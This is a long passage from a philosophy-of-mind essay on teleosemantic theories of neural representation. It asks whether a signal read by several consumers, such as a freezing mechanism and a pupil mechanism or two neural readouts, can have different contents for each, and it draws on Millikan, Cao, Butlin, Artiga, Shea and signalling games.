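Theories that do require consumers differ over how much a system must be able to do to count as one. One test case is the detector, a mechanism that responds to a very specific stimulus and has a particular effect downstream. In *Understanding Structural Representations*, Artiga gives the example of a cell in a cricket's ear that switches on at the ultrasound of a hunting bat, and the cricket escapes. Strict views deny that the cell's firing can be a genuine representation, while liberal views allow that it can, as can firing in the light-sensitive cells of the eye.

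Many defenders of strict views require something more like a map, with relations among internal states that mirror relations in the world. Artiga shows that the cricket's cell meets a loose version of this requirement. Suppose the cell fires 50 times faster when on than when off, and ultrasound has 20,000 times the frequency of ordinary background noise. One relation then corresponds to the other, and the cricket escapes because its cell's states match the sounds. A stricter version requires the system to use the relations themselves, as a traveller does when reading the distance between two cities off a map. The cricket's cell does not meet this version, and neither does a single linear readout, which uses only the current population state. Artiga doubts that any version of the requirement picks out a single, distinctively representational kind.

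Others put the extra demand on the consumer. Rosa Cao, whom Shea cites on the difficulty of finding consumers in the brain, argues that the receiver must be competent, meaning able to use the signals to obtain rewards from its environment, and must have some flexibility in how it responds. She concludes that signalling between single neurons is at most weakly semantic. Neurons may carry plenty of correlational information, but genuine representation of the outside world requires the whole organism as the receiver, and any particular set of neurons contributes only a little to it.

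Patrick Butlin, whom Artiga lists among the philosophers seeking stricter criteria, argues that a representation needs an active consumer. The hormone vasopressin, which the brain releases when the blood is too concentrated, makes the kidneys return more water to the blood. It has a producer and a consumer, so it is a representation on Millikan's theory, but Butlin objects that calling it one adds nothing to the causal explanation. Ants, by contrast, can run and turn without the chemical alarm that makes them rush towards its source, so one can explain how they move separately from how the alarm gets them to move at the right time.

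Butlin turns this into a condition on two mechanisms. The first is the narrowest mechanism that has the function of behaving differently when the signal occurs, and the second is the narrowest one that has the function of generating the resulting behaviour. The signal has an active consumer if neither mechanism is a component of the other. Butlin proposes that having an active consumer is sufficient for a signal with a producer and a consumer to be a representation, and he leaves open whether some signals qualify in another way.

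These tests give different results for a linear readout. Suppose the first target in the earlier example, which separates right from left, makes the monkey look right whenever its weighted sum is positive. Its consumer could be one postsynaptic neuron that computes this sum, the brain area containing that neuron, or the whole monkey.

| Test | One postsynaptic neuron | A brain area | The whole animal |
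|---|---|---|---|
| Millikan and Papineau: a suitable function | Yes, if selection or learning gave it one | Yes, if selection or learning gave it one | Yes |
| Cao: competence and flexibility | At most weakly | No, it only contributes | Yes |
| Butlin, where the behaviour is the consumer's own output | No | Doubtful | Yes |
| Butlin, where the behaviour is the eye movement | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the first row, the kind of learning matters. Shea points out that a general-purpose mechanism for finding patterns in sensory input has too vague a function to give a new state a specific content. Someone who learns the song of a loon, a water bird, may be tracking loons, one particular loon or a pattern of sound. Learning from rewards is more specific, as Fred Dretske argued. If a light goes on when there is a peanut on the right, and an animal learns to reach right when it sees the light, the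 peanut's location explains why the habit lasted. Similarly, if the postsynaptic neuron kept its synapses because looking right earned rewards when the dots drifted right, its function depends on rightward motion. But a single neuron's output rarely decides an eye movement by itself, so it is hard to credit the reward to that neuron rather than to the larger population it belongs to.

Whether the postsynaptic neuron passes Butlin's test depends on which behaviour is considered. It fails if the behaviour is its own spike, because the receptors that respond to incoming signals are part of the cell that generates the spike. It can pass if the behaviour is the eye movement, because the monkey's eye muscles and the circuits that drive them can make the same movement without it. Butlin finds the same ambiguity for whole brain areas. He discusses signals in the orbitofrontal cortex, a prefrontal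 region above the eyes, that represent how rewarding an outcome would be. These signals plausibly have an active consumer if their effect is an action, but this is questionable if their effect is to produce further signals about the value of actions. Butlin leans towards treating the action as the effect. However, his condition does not require identifying a separate consumer, so it can show that a signal is a representation without showing that it represents something for a particular target.

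Readout-relative content can arise only if consumers help determine content and a single animal contains more than one consumer. On Neander's theory, consumers do not help determine content. If neuron 3 has a response function, its firing represents whatever it has the function of responding to, whichever target receives the signal. Her theory also covers only sensory and perceptual states, and a prefrontal neuron's firing may not be one. Cao accepts that receivers matter, but she takes the receiver to be the whole organism, so neuron 3's two targets belong to one receiver. On Shea's later theory, content could vary with the task the system performs, but not simply because two cells weight the same input differently.

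Millikan's and Papineau's theories are the most compatible with readout-relative content, provided that brain areas or single neurons can have functions specific enough to make them consumers. The first target's past success would then depend on rightward motion and the second's on red. Whether neuron 3 would have two contents, or one that suits both targets, depends on what these theories imply about signals with several consumers.

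## What does a signal represent when several consumers use it differently?

Imagine a small animal whose visual system enters a state, R, when something dark looms overhead. R reaches two mechanisms. One makes the animal freeze, which helps only if a predator is near and otherwise takes time away from feeding. The other widens its pupils, which helps whenever the light has dropped. In the past, R usually occurred because of a cloud and sometimes because of a hawk. Widening the pupils helped in both cases, since a hawk overhead also blocks the light, but freezing helped only when there was a hawk. Now a dark cloud passes, R occurs, and the animal freezes and widens its pupils. Is R true or false?

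Consumer-based theories struggle with this question because three plausible claims cannot all be correct:

- R has exactly one content.
- R represents whatever condition a consumer of R needs for its response to succeed.
- R has two consumers, and they need different conditions.

If the last two claims hold, R has two contents, that a predator is near and that the light has dropped. This conflict is easy to miss in the usual definitions because they mention only one consumer. For example, Artiga, in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, defines content by what the signal's consumer needed in the past, which does not cover a signal whose two consumers needed different things. Cao would reject the claim that R has two consumers, since she takes the whole animal to be the receiver, but Millikan and Papineau allow mechanisms inside an animal to be consumers.

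### An older problem about one consumer

Whether a frog's signal represents a fly or a small dark thing is a different problem, because it arises with a single consumer. Artiga discusses it in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, using the example of a dragonfly. Certain dragonfly neurons fire only when a target about one or two degrees wide moves across the right part of the visual field. Their activity steers the dragonfly towards the target, and it catches its prey about 95% of the time. If it eats only mosquitoes, the neurons might represent a mosquito, something nutritious or something small and black. All three were present on every successful hunt, so the consumer's history does not favour any one of them.

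Artiga distinguishes the choice between properties of the same mosquito from the choice between stages of the causal chain, such as the mosquito and the pattern of light it casts on the retina. Looking at the consumer helps more with the second choice, because the motor system's job is to catch mosquitoes, not patterns of light.

In the cloud case, one condition held without the other many times while selection was shaping the consumers. Suppose we solved the older problem for each mechanism separately and found that freezing needs a predator, not just a dark shape, and that the pupil response needs dim light, not a particular pattern on the retina. We would still have two conditions for a single state to represent.

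### A single condition for both consumers

The least disruptive answer is that R represents a condition common to both consumers' successes. Whenever either response helped in the past, the light had dropped, since hawks dim it too. If R represents that the light has dropped, then R is true in the cloud case, and the animal freezes needlessly in response to a true signal. Many human beliefs fit this pattern. The belief that it is raining may lead someone to take an umbrella, close a window or cancel a picnic, and rain makes each worth doing.

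Freezing fits it less well, because dim light never made freezing useful. A defender can reply that the signal about the light is true and that freezing is a gamble worth taking, because hawks cause enough of the drops in light. But the same reply would make the vervet's eagle call about things moving in the sky, since looking up at any of them is also a sensible gamble. The false alarms that Papineau describes would then be true. The shared condition also tends to get weaker as a signal gains consumers, and eventually the consumers may have only background conditions in common.

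Another option is to combine the needs, so that R represents that a predator is near and the light has dropped. R is then false in the cloud case. Nicholas Agar answered the older problem in a similar way, proposing that the dragonfly's neurons represent all the candidates at once. Artiga objects that contents should roughly match those that scientists and ordinary people would assign, and that nobody thinks a dragonfly represents a black, nutritious, non-poisonous, fitness-enhancing mosquito.

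With two consumers, the conjunction has a worse flaw. Wider pupils helped mostly when there were clouds, so the pupil mechanism would owe its survival mainly to false signals. This differs from Papineau's imagined case of the vervets, in which a signal is false most of the time but keeps its content. The vervets' false alarms did them no good, and the true ones explain why the response lasted. In the cloud case, the supposedly false signals help explain why the pupil mechanism lasted.

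R might instead represent that a predator is near or the light has dropped, which is true in the cloud case. Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017), in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, accept disjunctive contents like this for a signal with one receiver. If a monkey's snake alarm has also given some protection against wild dogs, both dangers help to explain why the monkeys still respond to it, and both are part of its content. The disjunction differs from the shared condition when a random fluctuation produces R just as a fox creeps up in unchanged light. The disjunction is then true, although the light has not dropped.

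This doesn't quite bring back the disjunction problem, in which a signal's content grows until nothing counts as an error. A condition enters the content only if it helped to keep a response in place. An electric current that triggers R has never done so, and R is still false when there is no predator and no drop in the light. But freezing fails whenever the cause is a cloud, and if R is true in those cases, we can't explain the failures by saying that the signal was false.

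### A content for each consumer

If content is relative to a consumer, R represents a nearby predator for the freezing mechanism and a drop in the light for the pupil mechanism. In the case of the cloud, R is false for the freezing mechanism, which is why freezing failed, and true for the pupil mechanism, which is why the wider pupils helped. This is the kind of explanation consumer-based theories are meant to give. The two verdicts don't contradict each other, because they concern different mechanisms.

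The main objection is that a neuron may have thousands of targets, and if each gives it another content, "what the neuron represents" no longer picks out anything useful. The reply is that only consumers with suitable functions count, and that finding them is ordinary scientific work. Artiga's *Teleosemantic Modeling of Cognitive Representations* illustrates this with a debate about two brain areas involved in recognising faces. On one hypothesis, the occipital face area does early processing and sends its output to the fusiform face area. On another, the fusiform area makes a rough classification first and the occipital area then analyses the details. Some patients with a damaged occipital face area can still tell that they are looking at a face, which counts against the first hypothesis. Such evidence bears on which area sends the signal and which receives it.

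A critic can also describe the cloud case without relative content, by saying that R represents a drop in the light and that the freezing mechanism happens to need something more. This description fits the animal's behaviour equally well, but it gives up the principle that a consumer's needs determine content, because it applies that principle to the pupils and not to freezing. Anyone who prefers it needs a reason to favour one consumer, and the case as described does not supply one. Freezing may matter more to survival, but the pupils benefit more often.

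On a related view, a state can have several contents without each being assigned to a consumer. Some philosophers hold that a state represents whatever it has the function of varying with, even if that thing does not cause the state. When this gives a state several contents, they say that each serves a different explanatory aim. We could cite the predator to explain why the animal freezes and the light to explain why its pupils widen. When the cloud passes, R then has one true content and one false content. These verdicts match those of the consumer-relative view, but here the plurality comes from the aims of the people explaining the behaviour rather than from the animal's two mechanisms, which exist whether or not anyone studies them.

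Millikan already allows one signal to have two contents of different kinds. When a hen finds food, her call describes where the food is and directs her chicks to go there and eat. Millikan calls such signals pushmi-pullyu representations. The descriptive content is the condition that the chicks' response needs, and the directive content is the effect that the call has the function of producing. R could likewise direct one mechanism to freeze the animal and the other to widen its pupils. The animal can do both at once, and it does so when the cloud passes. The compatibility of these directives doesn't settle whether R is true, because the two consumers still need different descriptive contents.

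Artiga argues that Millikan's view implies that every representation necessarily has both descriptive and directive content, although Millikan thinks that some human mental states only describe or only direct. On the standard theory, every representation has a consumer whose success depends on some condition, which gives the representation descriptive content. The representation also has the function of getting that consumer to do something, which on Millikan's view gives it directive content.

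Her defenders can restrict directive content to states with a more or less automatic effect. A rat's signal that a light is on still counts as having one, even if it leads the rat to press a lever only when it is hungry. A human belief can lead to almost any action, so it would have only descriptive content. Artiga answers that a state with no particular effect, or set of effects, would have no definite descriptive content either, because nothing would settle which condition its consumer needs. His mention of a set of effects suggests a way to treat R, although he does not apply it to signals with several consumers. If R has the function of producing freezing and wider pupils together, the whole set succeeds when a predator is nearby and the light has dimmed, which is the conjunction again.

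### Content without the consumers' needs

Neander and Dretske avoid the conflict by letting the producer determine the content. If selection favoured the animal's visual system for responding to dark things looming overhead, R represents a dark thing looming overhead, whatever its consumers do. The cloud is dark and spreads across the sky, so R is probably true of it. If selection instead favoured responding only to objects on a collision course, R is false of the drifting cloud.

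One objection is that the visual system's function depends on its consumers, because the system survived by helping the animal to freeze and to see in dim light. These two benefits might give it two functions. Neander can reply, as with the kimu, that the benefits of responding do not determine what the system has the function of responding to. Her answer gives R a single content but, like the shared condition, does not explain why freezing fails.

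Information could also settle what R represents. Heemskerk (2024), in *How Informational Teleosemantics Works*, proposes that a representation's content is the item in the environment with which it shares the most mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. R usually follows clouds, so it is a better guide to the light than to predators. This measure therefore favours "the light has dropped", which is true in the case of the cloud. However, Heemskerk first uses functions to narrow the candidates to those that could explain a cognitive capacity. A function here is what a part contributes to a larger system, regardless of its history, as the philosopher Robert Cummins defines it. If freezing and adjusting the pupils are separate capacities, they may call for separate lists of candidates, and R could again have two contents.

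The remaining answer is that R has no determinate content. Some philosophers accept such indeterminacy and compare it to vagueness. There may be no fact about whether a man with thinning hair is bald, although other men clearly are or are not. On one version of this view, R is true when a hawk passes, because it is true on every reasonable candidate content, false when nothing has happened, and neither true nor false in the cloud case. Artiga finds it implausible that so many brain states lack definite contents, given that cognitive science seems to rely on such contents. A defender can reply that explanations often work with a range of candidates, and that indeterminacy in simple states need not spread to human beliefs. The comparison with vagueness is also weak because we can say exactly which consumer fails and which succeeds in the cloud case, whereas nobody can say exactly where baldness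 begins.

### Artiga's signalling games

Artiga identifies three features of the brain that the simple model of one sender and one receiver leaves out. The first is multiple connectivity. A neuron can have anywhere from one to about 100,000 synaptic inputs, and senders typically have many receivers. The second is isolation, which Cao raised as a problem. Most neurons act only on other neurons, many steps away from both the senses and the muscles. The third is feedback, in which later areas influence the earlier ones that send them signals.

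Artiga uses signalling games, simple mathematical models in which a sender observes the state of the world and a receiver acts on the sender's signal. The signals mean nothing at first. Strategies that earn higher payoffs become more common, and the players may reach a Nash equilibrium, where no player can do better by changing strategy alone. The equilibrium is strict if any such change makes the player worse off. Artiga proposes that this process gives senders and receivers the kind of functions that teleosemantics requires.

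Artiga's models are games taken from the philosopher Brian Skyrms, and each has a counterpart in the brain. In the game for multiple connectivity, two senders each observe part of the situation, and one receiver needs both signals to choose correctly. Cells in the brainstem likewise combine signals from the two ears to locate a sound. In the game for isolation, a sender passes a signal through an intermediary to a receiver, as touch signals pass through two relays between the skin and the cortex. In the game for feedback, the receiver first tells the sender which decision it faces, and the sender then chooses what to observe. Artiga compares this to an experiment in which cooling a motion-sensitive visual area in macaques weakened responses in earlier visual areas. In each game, players can evolve strategies that earn everyone the full payoff.

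These results answer the worry that teleosemantics cannot apply to complicated networks at all. They do not show what R represents, and Artiga says he leaves open what determines content. His model of multiple connectivity also has two senders and one receiver, which is the reverse of the cloud case. *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers* (Skyrms 2008) describes a game with one sender and two receivers, in which a team leader tells each member what to do. But the leader can send each member a separate signal, and all three players always receive the same payoff, so no single signal has to serve two different needs.

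### A game with one sender and two receivers

*Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) provides a better starting point. In its game, a sender makes a claim to two receivers, and the claim does not itself affect anyone's payoff. Each receiver has her own payoffs, and the sender's payoff is the sum of what he gets from his dealings with each. The game has only two states of the world, so the cloud case needs a third. In the cloud case, the visual system is the sender and either produces R or stays quiet, and both mechanisms receive the same signal. The payoffs below are invented, and the sender gets the total of the two receivers' payoffs.

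| State | Probability | Freeze | Carry on | Widen pupils | Leave pupils |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | 0.1 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Cloud | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Clear sky | 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

Suppose the sender produces R for hawks and clouds, and both mechanisms respond to it. Given R, the probability of a hawk is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. Freezing earns 0.25 × 6 = 1.5 on average, while carrying on would earn 0.75. Widening the pupils earns 3, while leaving them alone would earn 0. When the sender is quiet, the sky is clear, so the best responses are to carry on and leave the pupils alone. The sender cannot do better either. If it stayed quiet for a cloud, it would gain 1 from the freezing mechanism and lose 3 from the pupils. These strategies therefore form a strict equilibrium.

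The sender would do best to produce R only for hawks if the freezing mechanism were the only consumer, and for both hawks and clouds if the pupils were. Farrell and Gibbons found that adding a second audience can prevent honest communication with the first, or make it possible where it was not before. The effect here is milder, since adding the pupils only makes R less informative for the freezing mechanism.

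The six answers give these results at the equilibrium:

| Answer | What R represents | When a cloud passes |
|---|---|---|
| Shared condition | The light has dropped | True |
| Conjunction | There is a hawk and the light has dropped | False |
| Disjunction | There is a hawk or the light has dropped | True |
| One content per consumer | A hawk for the freezing mechanism, a drop in the light for the pupils | False for freezing, true for the pupils |
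| Producer or information | There is a hawk or a cloud | True |
| No determinate content | Unsettled between a hawk and a drop in the light | Neither |

Hawks always dim the light in this game, so the shared condition, the disjunction and "a hawk or a cloud" are true in the same states. Mutual information supports the informational answer, since R shares about 0.97 bits with whether the light has dropped and only 0.14 bits with whether there is a hawk.

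Shea and colleagues calculate a signal's content from payoffs and call the result functional content. Each player's baseline is its average payoff if the receivers ignore all signals and do whatever is best overall. The baseline is 0.9 for the freezing mechanism, 1.8 for the pupils and 2.7 for the sender. A state of the world counts towards a signal's content only if the signal occurs in that state and both sender and receiver then do better than their baselines. The state's weight is the smaller of their two gains multiplied by the state's probability given the signal, and the weights are scaled to add up to 1.

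For the sender and the freezing mechanism, only the hawk counts, because freezing for a cloud earns 0. For the sender and the pupils, both states count. The smaller of their two gains is 1.2 for a hawk and 0.3 for a cloud, so the weights are 0.25 × 1.2 = 0.3 and 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.225, or 57% and 43% after scaling. The method therefore supports a separate content for each consumer if we apply it to one receiver at a time. If we require all three players to beat their baselines, only the hawk counts, as on the conjunction. Shea and colleagues designed the method for a single receiver, so it includes no rule for choosing between these extensions. They also note that, strictly, even a sender and a single receiver can have different weights if they benefit to different degrees.

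The result also depends on whose payoffs we count. Artiga takes from Cao three kinds of reward that could preserve how a neuron responds: benefits to the cell or its synapses, the success of a group of neurons that learns together, and the reproduction of the whole animal. These can conflict. If only reproduction matters, all three players should receive the sender's total. The equilibrium stays the same, but everyone now gets 9 for a hawk and 3 for a cloud, against a baseline of 2.7. R then has a single functional content for both receivers, weighted 87.5% towards the hawk and 12.5% towards the cloud. This favours the disjunction, but it also credits freezing with a benefit that comes entirely from the pupils. The animal would do better if it widened its pupils for a cloud and kept feeding. Separate contents are easier to defend where learning adjusts each target's synapses according to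 that target's own success.

The conflict also depends on how many signals are available. With a third signal, the visual system could send one for hawks and another for clouds, and stay quiet under a clear sky, so each mechanism could respond correctly every time. The pupils would still need to respond only to dim light, so the hawk signal might still have two contents, but both would be true unless the visual system mistook something else for a hawk.

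## Can a single neuron represent different things for different readouts?

In the cloud example, the freezing mechanism and the pupil mechanism each received only the signal R. But a target in the cortex usually receives a neuron's firing along with that of many other neurons, so two targets of one neuron may be using different signals.

### Two codes

Suppose the ab neuron in the earlier three-neuron code has two targets. The "both" target detects displays that are red and rightward, and gives the ab neuron a weight of +1. The "exactly one" target detects displays with just one of these features (XOR), and gives the ab neuron a weight of −2. When the ab neuron fires, it pushes the "both" target towards "yes" and the "exactly one" target towards "no".

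Hacohen and Vishne, in *Neural Representations Without Original Content*, give a simpler example, with two neurons that both mix the features X and Y:

n₁ = ½X + ½Y
n₂ = ½X − ½Y

X could be the strength of rightward motion and Y the strength of redness, with negative values for leftward motion and greenness. The rates n₁ and n₂ are measured relative to each neuron's baseline, so they can also be negative. Their sum is X, and their difference, n₁ − n₂, is Y. If X is 6 and Y is 2, n₁ is 4 and n₂ is 2. An "X target" that adds the rates gets 6, and a "Y target" that subtracts n₂ from n₁ gets 2. Both targets give n₁ a weight of +1, so you can't tell from that weight alone which feature a target is using n₁ for.

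### The argument for relative content

Codes like these suggest an argument that one neuron's firing has different contents for different consumers. For n₁, it goes as follows:

1. The X target and the Y target are both consumers, because learning kept each one's synapses for what its output did for the animal.
2. What a state represents for a consumer is the condition that the consumer's response needs in order to succeed.
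3. The X target's response succeeds when its output matches X, and the Y target's when its output matches Y.
4. The state that each target consumes is the firing of n₁.
5. Therefore, the firing of n₁ represents a value of X for the X target and a value of Y for the Y target.

Cao would reject the first premise and Neander the second. Even if we accept both, the fourth premise looks false, because neither target could do its job with n₁ alone. A rate of 4 in n₁ fits X = 6 and Y = 2, but also X = 2 and Y = 6, or X = −1 and Y = 9. The X target responds to the sum of the two rates, so it gives the same output for the population states (4, 2), (5, 1) and (3, 3). Geometrically, it responds to the state's projection onto the direction (1, 1), which is how far the state lies along that direction. The Y target responds to the projection onto (1, −1). If these projections are the vehicles, there are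 two vehicles with one content each, so no state has two contents.

Errors support this way of counting. The table shows what happens when X is 6, Y is 2 and noise disturbs the neurons in different ways.

| Disturbance | n₁ | n₂ | X target's output | Y target's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| n₁ rises by 1 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| Both rise by 1 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| n₁ rises by 1, n₂ falls by 1 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |

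When noise changes only n₁'s firing rate, both outputs are wrong by the same amount. Only one output is wrong only when noise changes both neurons' rates. In the last two rows n₁ fires at the same rate, but the error occurs at the X target in one row and at the Y target in the other. This difference lies in the pattern across both neurons, whereas relative content was supposed to explain how a signal can be false for one consumer and true for another. Hacohen and Vishne make the related point that perpendicular directions allow a population to misrepresent one feature while representing the others correctly.

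In the three-neuron code, the "both" target gives the a and b neurons a weight of zero, so it uses only the ab neuron's firing. The "exactly one" target reads all three neurons along the direction (1, 1, −2). The argument needs the fourth premise to be true of both targets, but it is true only of the "both" target.

### Can two vehicles share all their neurons?

It may seem odd to call the sum and the difference two vehicles, since both consist only of the firing of n₁ and n₂.

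*The realizers and vehicles of mental representation* distinguishes a vehicle from its realizer, the physical structure that plays the vehicle's role. Whether two neural structures realize the same vehicle depends on which of their non-semantic properties affect the mechanisms that use them. The philosopher Robert Rupert claims that people are more likely to report seeing a face when more face representations are active in the relevant brain area. The paper argues that more activity would mean more vehicles only if some process behaved differently towards each one. The sum and the difference meet this condition, because the X target responds only to the sum and the Y target only to the difference.

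Burnston, in *Contents, Vehicles, and Complex Data Analysis in Neuroscience*, argues that the prefrontal cortex has overlapping vehicles. He starts from Shea's interpretation of the recordings by Mante and colleagues, in which one vehicle represents context and another varies along two dimensions, motion and colour. Burnston asks why motion and colour don't each have their own vehicle, or why context isn't a third dimension of the same vehicle. Dividing up the tissue cannot settle this, because individual cells mix the variables. He proposes that a system has distinct vehicles for several contents if variation in each has a distinct effect on the system's dynamics, and if those effects lead the system to perform its task. Such vehicles can overlap completely in their physical parts.

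Shea's interpretation would not support the argument for relative content either. On this interpretation, a vehicle with two dimensions is like a pin on a map. Its content is a single place, although someone might only want to know how far north that place is. If the pin is too far east, it is in the wrong place for everyone, including the person who only checks its latitude. The view that one content has several uses is the weaker rival of the thesis.

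Hacohen and Vishne count in a third way, taking the whole population as the vehicle. They hold that the same population state carries both contents, and they use this premise to argue that such contents depend partly on researchers. On this view, populations can have multiple contents but single neurons cannot, since neither neuron's rate reveals X or Y by itself. However, the population state is more fine-grained than anything either target responds to. The X target responds identically to (4, 2) and (5, 1), so it is hard to see why the difference between them should matter to what it consumes.

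The objection about shared parts also applies only to the neurons that send the signals. The axon of n₁ branches, and its spikes arrive at physically separate synapses on the X target and the Y target. The addition and the subtraction happen in different cells.

### Representations at the origin and at the input

Edwards (2016), in *Distinguishing Representations as Origin and Representations as Input*, builds a theory around the difference between sending and receiving. He compares a neural representation to a flashing neon sign. The sign represents a drink in one sense, but it can only function as a representation if its light reaches a consumer in the street. In the brain, a representation-as-origin is a pattern of firing across many cells, while a representation-as-input is a pattern of signals that arrive together in a single cell's dendrites, the branches that receive its inputs.

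One pattern of firing can supply many different inputs. Edwards imagines a million visual cells, of which 73,456 are active. Perhaps only 6,228 of these send branches to each cell in one group further forward in the brain, while 18,992 send branches to each cell in another. He concludes that a bank of cells holds one representation-as-origin but as many representations-as-input as it has cells. Silent inputs also matter. A red leftward display reaches the "exactly one" target as (1, 0, 0) and a red rightward one as (1, 1, 1), so the ab neuron's silence is part of the difference between them.

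In the X/Y code, then, one pattern of firing becomes two inputs, each with its own consumer. This agrees with counting two directions as two vehicles, although an input in Edwards's sense is more specific than a projection. The patterns (4, 2) and (5, 1) are different inputs to the X target, even if a cell that adds the two values in each pattern produces the same output for both. Edwards also argues, far more contentiously, that each perceptual experience must belong to a single cell, but the distinction between origin and input doesn't depend on that claim.

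### Contribution and content

If a stray electric current raises n₁ from 4 to 5, the error is in n₁, not n₂. One might therefore say that n₁ has its own content, which the current has made false. Edwards assigns content to single cells for a different reason. A cell's branches join different signals at different targets, so he gives its firing a small piece of meaning of its own, which it contributes to each combination. He takes this content to be the same at every target, although the same anatomy seemed to support relative content.

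Suppose n₂ is firing as it should, at (X − Y)/2. The X target's readout, n₁ + (X − Y)/2, then equals X only if n₁ is (X + Y)/2. The Y target's readout, n₁ − (X − Y)/2, equals Y under the same condition. So for either target, n₁ contributes correctly only when it matches the average of X and Y.

The same is true of the ab neuron. The "exactly one" target needs it to fire only for red rightward displays, because only then do a and b add up to 2 and need cancelling. The "both" target needs it to fire for the same displays. In general, if a target's graded output is correct when all its inputs are in order, the target needs every neuron to which it gives a nonzero weight to fire at its proper rate. A neuron's contribution therefore has the same standard of correctness for every such target, whatever the weights. If these contributions have contents, the codes support only the weaker claim that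 one content has several uses.

A contribution probably has no content at all on a consumer-based theory. Neither target responds to the average of motion and redness by itself, and this average did not make either target's past responses succeed. Edwards draws on the neuroscientist Horace Barlow's suggestion that cells representing parts of a face combine like words in a sentence. The word "not" makes the same contribution to thousands of sentences, and someone can use it by mistake in any of them, but it is neither true nor false on its own.

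Targets with only two possible outputs complicate this because they can tolerate some error. In the example from the first section, noise in neuron 3 caused an error in the motion target but not in the colour target, so whether the neuron's contribution is good enough depends on the target. But how much error a target can tolerate depends on its other inputs and on how close their total is to the threshold. This tolerance reflects how well a sum withstands noise, and does not determine a condition in the world that neuron 3 represents.

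### Targets with few inputs

The fourth premise is more plausible when a target depends on very few neurons. Rathkopf discusses an example in *Neural Information and the Problem of Objectivity*: H1, a neuron in the blowfly's visual system that tracks horizontal movement of the scene across the eye. The fly has one H1 for each eye, and each connects to cells that control how the fly turns horizontally in flight. Rathkopf considers the anatomy strong evidence that no other perceptual neuron contributes so directly to this part of flight control. For such a target, the relevant direction in the space of population states is close to the axis of a single neuron, so that neuron's firing is a good candidate for the vehicle.

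H1 makes single-neuron content more credible, but relative content also requires a second consumer with different needs. One of Rathkopf's models is easy to adapt to this case. An imaginary nocturnal animal has a perceptual neuron with one state each for bright, dusk and dark, and a motor neuron that controls its movement. It is bright half the time, dusk a quarter of the time and dark a quarter of the time, so the perceptual neuron carries 1.5 bits of information about the light. If the motor neuron cannot distinguish the dusk state from the dark state, only 1 bit is usable, and Rathkopf argues that this is the figure that matters biologically.

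We can add a second motor neuron that does distinguish the dusk and dark states and drives a response suited only to dusk. One night the perceptual neuron enters its dusk state although the night is fully dark. The added motor neuron's response fails, but the original's succeeds because it only needs the light not to be bright. Both motor neurons use only the perceptual neuron's firing, so the argument's fourth premise holds, and the same firing is false for the added motor neuron and true for the original.

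One reply is that the perceptual neuron's state may represent dusk, with the original motor neuron using only part of that content. Rathkopf's result doesn't rule this out, since he denies that these quantities of information measure meaning. Another reply is to split the vehicle again, because one motor neuron is sensitive to "the dusk state" and the other only to "the dusk or dark state". This second reply doesn't work for the cloud, where both mechanisms respond to the same signal being on or off.

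### Does one decoder have priority?

Eliasmith (2005), in *Neurosemantics and Categories*, gives one kind of decoding priority over the rest, whereas the discussion so far has treated all actual readouts equally. He treats neural representation as a code, which requires ways to encode a signal in spikes and to decode it. A representational decoder recovers the variable that the population represents, while a transformational decoder extracts other information and so computes a function of that variable. To tell them apart, he proposes that a population represents the variable that all the other decodings are functions of.

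Suppose we can decode both an object's position, x, and its square, x², from the same neurons. If positions to the left of the midline are negative, x determines x² but not the reverse, because 10 degrees left and 10 degrees right both give 100. The population therefore represents position. If objects only ever appear on the right, each variable determines the other and the rule produces a tie. Eliasmith breaks such ties in favour of the variable whose units belong to a coherent and useful theory, which here is position because, unlike its square, it is a standard category in the sciences.

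The rule implies that the population in the three-neuron code represents colour and motion, since these determine whether a display has both features or exactly one. The two targets compute different functions of this single content. In the X/Y code, neither feature is a function of the other, so the population has to represent the pair (X, Y). Eliasmith allows for this, because on his account populations can represent vectors (lists of numbers). He makes representation relative to a system, but that system is the whole nervous system, so two targets in one brain do not produce two contents.

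The rule stops contents from multiplying, but only by assuming a decoder that may not exist in the brain. Suppose the "both" target and the "exactly one" target are the only consumers. Neither output determines the other, because a display without both features may have one or none, and a display without exactly one may have both or none. So neither target's decoding satisfies the rule, and we reach colour and motion only by adding a decoding that neither target performs. The number of features present (0, 1 or 2) would also determine both outputs, and it contains less information than colour and motion do.

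Which variable we choose affects what counts as an error. Suppose the display is red and leftward, but noise puts the population in the state for green and rightward, (0, 1, 0). On Eliasmith's rule, the population misrepresents both colour and motion. Yet both targets give the right answer, because the display does have exactly one of the two features. A consumer-based theory gives us no reason to call this a mistake unless some other target uses colour or motion separately. In Eliasmith's defence, it would be strange if a population's content changed every time a new target connected to it, and his rule makes content more stable. But the rule describes what a population makes available to its targets better than it describes what those targets need.

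### Where relative content remains

The thesis holds for a single neuron only when at least two targets rely almost entirely on that neuron and need different conditions. Mixed selectivity, if anything, makes such cases rarer, because a target usually has to combine a mixed neuron with others to get anything useful from it.

A single direction may still represent different things for different readouts when two consumers read the same projection for different purposes, as in the case of the cloud. How often this happens depends on how similar the targets' weights are. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. If two targets share 1,000 inputs and their weights are random and equally likely to be positive or negative, the cosine is typically within about 0.03 of zero. If the weights are random but all positive, between 0 and 1,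 it is about 0.75. Long-range cortical connections are mostly excitatory, so many pairs of targets may read overlapping directions, and whether they consume the same signal is a matter of degree.

The whole pattern of synaptic input to a cell has only one immediate consumer, the cell itself, so its content can't vary from one consumer to another. But the cell's output may go to several targets, and if two of them rely on it alone for different purposes, it is in the same position as R.

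## Does content relative to a readout depend on the researcher?

If content is relative to a consumer, then when a dark cloud passes, R is false for the freezing mechanism and true for the pupil mechanism. Hacohen and Vishne argue that such contents can't be purely biological facts. Their reasoning implies that R is false for the freezing mechanism partly because researchers chose to consider that mechanism by itself.

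### The argument from content multiplicity

Hacohen and Vishne use "content multiplicity" for cases in which one vehicle has several distinct contents. Their argument, which Vishne's list of publications gives as a 2024 preprint with no journal, has the following steps:

1. Neuroscientists regard the same population state as representing several things, such as motion and colour.
2. To represent X is to represent only X.
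3. So each content must be relative to a different factor, such as a function or a coding direction.
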